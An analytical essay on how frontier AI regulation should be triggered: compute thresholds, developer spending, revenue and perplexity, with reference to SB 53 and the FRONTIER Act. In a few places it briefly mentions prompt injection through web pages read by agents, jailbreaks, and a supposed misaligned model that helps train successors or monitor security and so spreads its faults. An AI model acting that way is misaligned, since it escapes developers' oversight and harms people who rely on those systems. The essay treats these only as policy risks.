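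### Training across several sites

In October 2024 Ball also wrote in Hyperdimensional that developers were learning to train one model across several data centers, which could make it harder for governments to see a run's total compute. He wasn't very worried about OpenAI and its main rivals, and he doubted that the most extreme version, with volunteers contributing their home computers, would happen. He argued that the technique would probably improve because almost everyone in AI research would benefit from it.

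Transformer's essay replied that secret training of a frontier model is very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government, with a good chance of eventually being found out. This argument is convincing for large companies, and Ball largely agreed about them. It applies less to the other actors he had in mind.

The main obstacle for decentralized training projects is a shortage of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained by loosely connected networks had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4. Slow internet connections make such training less efficient, though Epoch AI thinks engineers can overcome much of that. The compute behind these projects had grown about twentyfold a year, against fivefold at the frontier.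 At those rates they would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to gather enough chips to do so this decade. They could pass a fixed threshold sooner. The largest training run had used at most about 6 × 10^23 operations, and one more year of twentyfold growth would take such runs just past the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Large companies already train models across several clusters of chips. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute available for GPT-4.5. Microsoft and Google are connecting their giant data centers for the same purpose. This doesn't hide much from a regulator, since Epoch AI considers compute easy to track when a few companies own the sites and link them with dedicated cables. The legal threshold also applies to the total compute across all sites. So far, training across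 several sites is a much weaker objection to thresholds than o1 was.

### What recent models suggest

Poleg's chart in *Frontier training compute*, based on Epoch AI data up to August 2026, shows that the compute used in the largest training runs is still growing exponentially. But the largest runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 operations, and that Meta's larger Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat them. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the smaller leading models, was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

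There is little evidence about how much compute was used to train the strongest models of 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It cited leaked information that placed Mythos in a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and suggested that unusually high compute might explain part of its jump in capability. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that Mythos and an OpenAI model called Spud each used about 10^27 operations. The estimate assumes that each company ran a 300-megawatt cluster for three months at 40% of its rated speed, so it is based on what the hardware could do and is weaker evidence than a disclosure. If it is roughly right, a 10^26 threshold would still cover some of the most capable models.

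Google's experience also supports the view that compute matters. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above its long-run trend on an internal measure of capability, which Google credited to more compute and organizational investment. In an interview described in 龙's Chinese news report *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that its cloud business gives up short-term revenue so that frontier research has enough compute. He added that some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient algorithms.

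Google's explanation doesn't show that the final training run was larger, because developers also use compute for experiments, which don't count towards a model's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year it replaced GPT-4.5 with a better model that took less compute to train. A regulator looking only at OpenAI's flagship model would have seen a decline that year, even though the company's total compute grew.

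## Ball's alternative: regulate large developers

Ball's own proposals changed considerably between 2024 and 2025. In April 2024 he relied mostly on existing law, voluntary standards and testing guidance. A year later, in his manuscript *A Framework for the Private Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed that governments authorize private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. Neither plan needed a threshold, because the first created no new duties and the second applied only to developers that volunteered.

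Once Ball supported mandatory rules, he needed a trigger other than compute. In a July 2025 paper, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed using a company's size, and in October he turned the idea into a draft federal statute. In the Hyperdimensional post that introduced the draft, he wrote that there was enough real-world evidence of frontier AI helping with cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify "modest policy action". He had also changed his mind about liability, and now expected the existing common law, the judge-made rules under which people sue for negligence, to work well for at least a few years.

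### The spending trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample text for a law covering any company or person that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Frontier research means work on models trained on large and varied data and intended to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical human or better. Lawmakers could instead choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

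They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. That list changes more slowly than the models do, so they expect lawmakers to revise a spending trigger less often than a compute threshold, and officials without technical training can follow changes to the list. A high enough spending trigger also exempts startups and saves time for regulators, who have limited AI expertise.

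In 2024 Ball cited bank regulation to show what was wrong with compute thresholds, but the paper treats it as a model for regulating AI. US law often regulates financial firms according to their size, whereas it regulates medicines one drug at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the products behave. A drug takes years to develop, and its manufacturer rarely does anything after it ships that makes it riskier. A bank serves its customers continuously, and a lapse in its processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like a bank. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, or hide instructions in web pages that an AI agent will read, and these attacks can do great damage through a model that has no catastrophic abilities of its own.

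The analogy works well for continuous oversight but less well for incentives. Ball argued in 2024 that banks want to grow, while AI companies want to use less compute. Research spending is also a cost, so a spending trigger could have the same flaw. But Anthropic has economized on individual models while spending billions of dollars a quarter on compute. Even if much of that went to serving customers, the company would almost certainly still meet a $1 billion annual test. This is probably the best evidence for Ball's trigger, and it appeared more than a year after the paper.

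### Risks outside any one model

Some dangers have little to do with a model's properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a powerful algorithm badly, so that a foreign adversary steals it and builds strong models of its own. They also imagine a developer that fails to vet its staff, allowing an insider to sabotage its safety systems, and another that quietly abolishes the internal body meant to prevent such incidents.

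Other dangers come from models used together, such as many small models working in parallel. A developer might also have a very capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that contains it. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but together they could be. A misaligned model (one that behaves in ways its developer didn't intend) could also help train its successors or monitor the company's security, which could spread the problem to systems that had passed their own tests.

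Model-based rules also have to define when a model is new. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and adjust existing models, and a law that required a full disclosure after every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require covered companies to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or deploying. Between those reports, companies would disclose major decisions, whether or not they call the result a new model.

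These are good reasons to regulate everything a company does, but weaker reasons to reject compute as the trigger, because a law can use a compute threshold to choose the companies and then impose duties on all their activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves suggest that a statute might apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, perhaps with a spending test as well, and call this a possible "sensible, intermediate step". Such a law would still have the drawbacks of measuring training compute, but it would cover insider threats and stolen algorithms.

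### The draft statute

Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, left compute out entirely. The draft has two disclosure duties, each with its own trigger:

| Duty | Who has it |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a safety and security framework | Developers with at least $1 billion in frontier AI research spending over the past 36 months |
| Publish a model specification | Developers with at least 25 million monthly US users, if minors may foreseeably use their products, and developers of any language model made mainly for children |

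The user count is an average over twelve months. The safety framework sets out which capabilities the developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and when it would stop training or deployment. It also covers the security of unreleased models, internal use, and the names of the people responsible. The model specification describes how the developer wants its model to behave, including how the model should resolve conflicting instructions and what protections it has for children. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties the same way it enforces the rules against unfair or deceptive business practices.

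Ball separated the triggers because the two documents suit different businesses. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, probably has enough users to trigger the second duty but spends too little on research to trigger the first. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily but plans to release nothing until it has built "superintelligence". Ball thought the public should know how that company handles the risks, but he saw no sense in requiring a specification for an unreleased product.

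The spending threshold in Ball's draft statute, a billion dollars over 36 months, averages $333 million a year. That is a third of the paper's figure, so the statute would cover smaller companies. The draft also drops the paper's clause about planned spending. A newly covered developer would have to publish its framework within 120 days of the threshold first appearing in its audited accounts, which could be well after it had trained the relevant model. Heim and Koessler valued compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Ball's draft loses that advantage, but lawmakers could regain it by restoring the clause.

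The draft also covers algorithm theft, one of the paper's main examples, only loosely. Its list of critical safety incidents includes the theft of unreleased model weights but doesn't mention the theft of an algorithm, though a developer would have to describe how it protects "sensitive artifacts", which might include algorithms.

In return for these disclosures, Ball wanted Congress to bar states for three years from imposing new duties on AI developers related to pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

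### Objections to regulating by size

The objection that a company might split its research among several subsidiaries, so that none reaches $1 billion, is weak. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. So few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would also be obvious. Ball's draft adds together the spending of all companies under common control, and presumes control from a 25 percent share of the votes. Deciding which spending counts is a more practical difficulty, since the draft includes costs "predominantly attributable" to frontier research and excludes general overhead. A company near the line could argue over that for a long time, much as it could argue over how to count failed training runs, but the answer makes no difference for a company far above the line.

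Dangerous models from smaller developers are a much harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread widely, a law that covers only the largest companies won't be enough. They suggest a separate regime for smaller developers if there are few of them, and also suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Restrictions on owning or using powerful models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

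A dollar threshold also becomes less effective as technology improves, because the same capability costs less every year. Ball objects that when a compute threshold follows the frontier, other companies soon reach the same capabilities without any duties. That objection applies to his own trigger too. The spending test is better at keeping the leading companies covered when they find cheaper methods, but it offers no clear improvement for the companies behind them.

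Laws that measure a developer's size by sales miss companies that spend heavily but have no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence. Ball's spending test would cover that company once it had spent enough.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, defended compute thresholds three months before the entity-based paper. They work with the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in their own names to a group advising California on frontier AI. They agreed with the group that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were for the time being better than developer-based thresholds. They argued that the special problems of advanced general-purpose models come from the models, while the companies that make them vary considerably. Their reasons for preferring compute were much the same as Heim and Koessler's. They added that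 a developer usually knows whether its model is above the threshold, because models differ in compute by factors of ten.

They also responded to the argument from inference. Using more compute at inference improves a model's answers, but when two models use the same amount, the one trained with more compute still tends to do better. This holds when other things are equal, and Anthropic's recent models suggest that they often aren't.

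Arnold and Bernardo expected any fixed compute threshold to become obsolete, for the same reasons as Ball. They proposed making updates central to the law, with regular reviews, a competent agency and a clause stating which models the law is meant to cover, so that the agency couldn't extend it to ordinary chatbots. They noted that the final version of SB 1047 had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. They also recommended exempting small businesses and using capability tests as a second filter after compute. Their position is closer to Ball's than it appears, because a compute threshold that exempts small companies is partly a test of company size.

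### Capability triggers and perplexity

A law could apply directly to any model with dangerous capabilities, without using a proxy. The Center for Data Innovation favors a "dynamic, capability-based definition" of frontier models, so that lawmakers don't regulate everything that crosses "yesterday's compute threshold".

Ball and Ramakrishnan distrust this approach mainly because it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, or not to publish what they find, since finding one would bring them under the law. That would be a serious loss because the public depends heavily on the companies' own research into these risks. Experts also disagree about which behaviors are dangerous and how to measure them, and dangerous behavior may first appear during training, when testing is hardest. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to help settle such questions, which it can't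 do if it applies only after they are answered. They would cautiously consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities.

The objection about testing is convincing against a law with no other trigger, but much weaker when compute, as Arnold and Bernardo suggest, or company size determines who must test. Ball's draft works this way, since a company's spending brings it under the law and the company then sets its own capability thresholds. A milder version of the bad incentive remains, because the draft treats the first crossing of a threshold as a safety incident, and a developer could avoid incidents by setting its thresholds high.

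OpenAI, Ball's employer since July 2026, has suggested another measure. On 30 November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) says that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss, measures how well the model predicts text.

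A perplexity threshold would answer Ball's objection about algorithmic efficiency. It measures loss directly, which removes the first link in Heim and Koessler's chain from compute to risk. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model may fall below a compute threshold but would still meet a perplexity threshold.

A limit based on perplexity doesn't resolve Ball's objection about o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), where he published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers can easily game it, and that limits based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last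 point resembles Ball's complaint that a compute threshold rewards companies for saving compute, but the problem is more serious with perplexity because developers already have a productive way to improve models that perplexity doesn't capture well.

### State laws and the federal bill

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with additional duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. The state's technology department must review these definitions every year and submit recommendations, according to another legal analysis on JD Supra.

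New York's RAISE Act also combines compute and revenue, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) treats the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as enacted and calls their transparency provisions substantially identical to California's. Illinois added an independent audit requirement, which had not taken effect when he wrote in July 2026.

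Ball accepted the substance of California's SB 53. In the post introducing his draft, he wrote that his safety disclosure duty "builds off" the law, and noted that many large companies had ended up supporting it. But he replaced its trigger, which matters for a company like Safe Superintelligence. It has no products or revenue, so it can't qualify as a large frontier developer under SB 53 however much it spends. SB 53 and Ball's draft may both allow vague disclosures. Bullock writes that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. Ball's draft requires more detail and lets the Federal Trade Commission write rules on format, but a determined company might still reveal little.

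Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill developed from the same framework (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In late August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee markup in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

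The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, and the duties accumulate from one to the next. Revenue and spending count over 36 months and include affiliates:

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when deploying a frontier model; report safety incidents |
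| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed private organization |

The bill's spending test for large developers uses the same amount and period as Ball's draft. Its licensed assessors resemble the private bodies he proposed in April 2025, although his scheme was voluntary and the bill's is compulsory. The revenue threshold is low enough to cover most companies that sell anything, but it would exclude a company with no product.

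However, the tiers apply only to companies that train a model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company that spends $10 billion without training one has no duties. A company that does qualify has to apply its framework only to its frontier models, meaning those above the threshold. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and this power also covers only frontier models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside both provisions. Ball's draft requires the developer to state which models its framework covers and give reasons for leaving any out.

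The bill includes the kind of updating mechanism Arnold and Bernardo wanted. A new Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms and hardware into account, and could raise them but not lower them. This addresses Ball's fear that the law would come to cover too many developers, but not the problem of capable models that need less compute. The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. A different federal bill from 2025 also starts with a threshold of 10^26. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.
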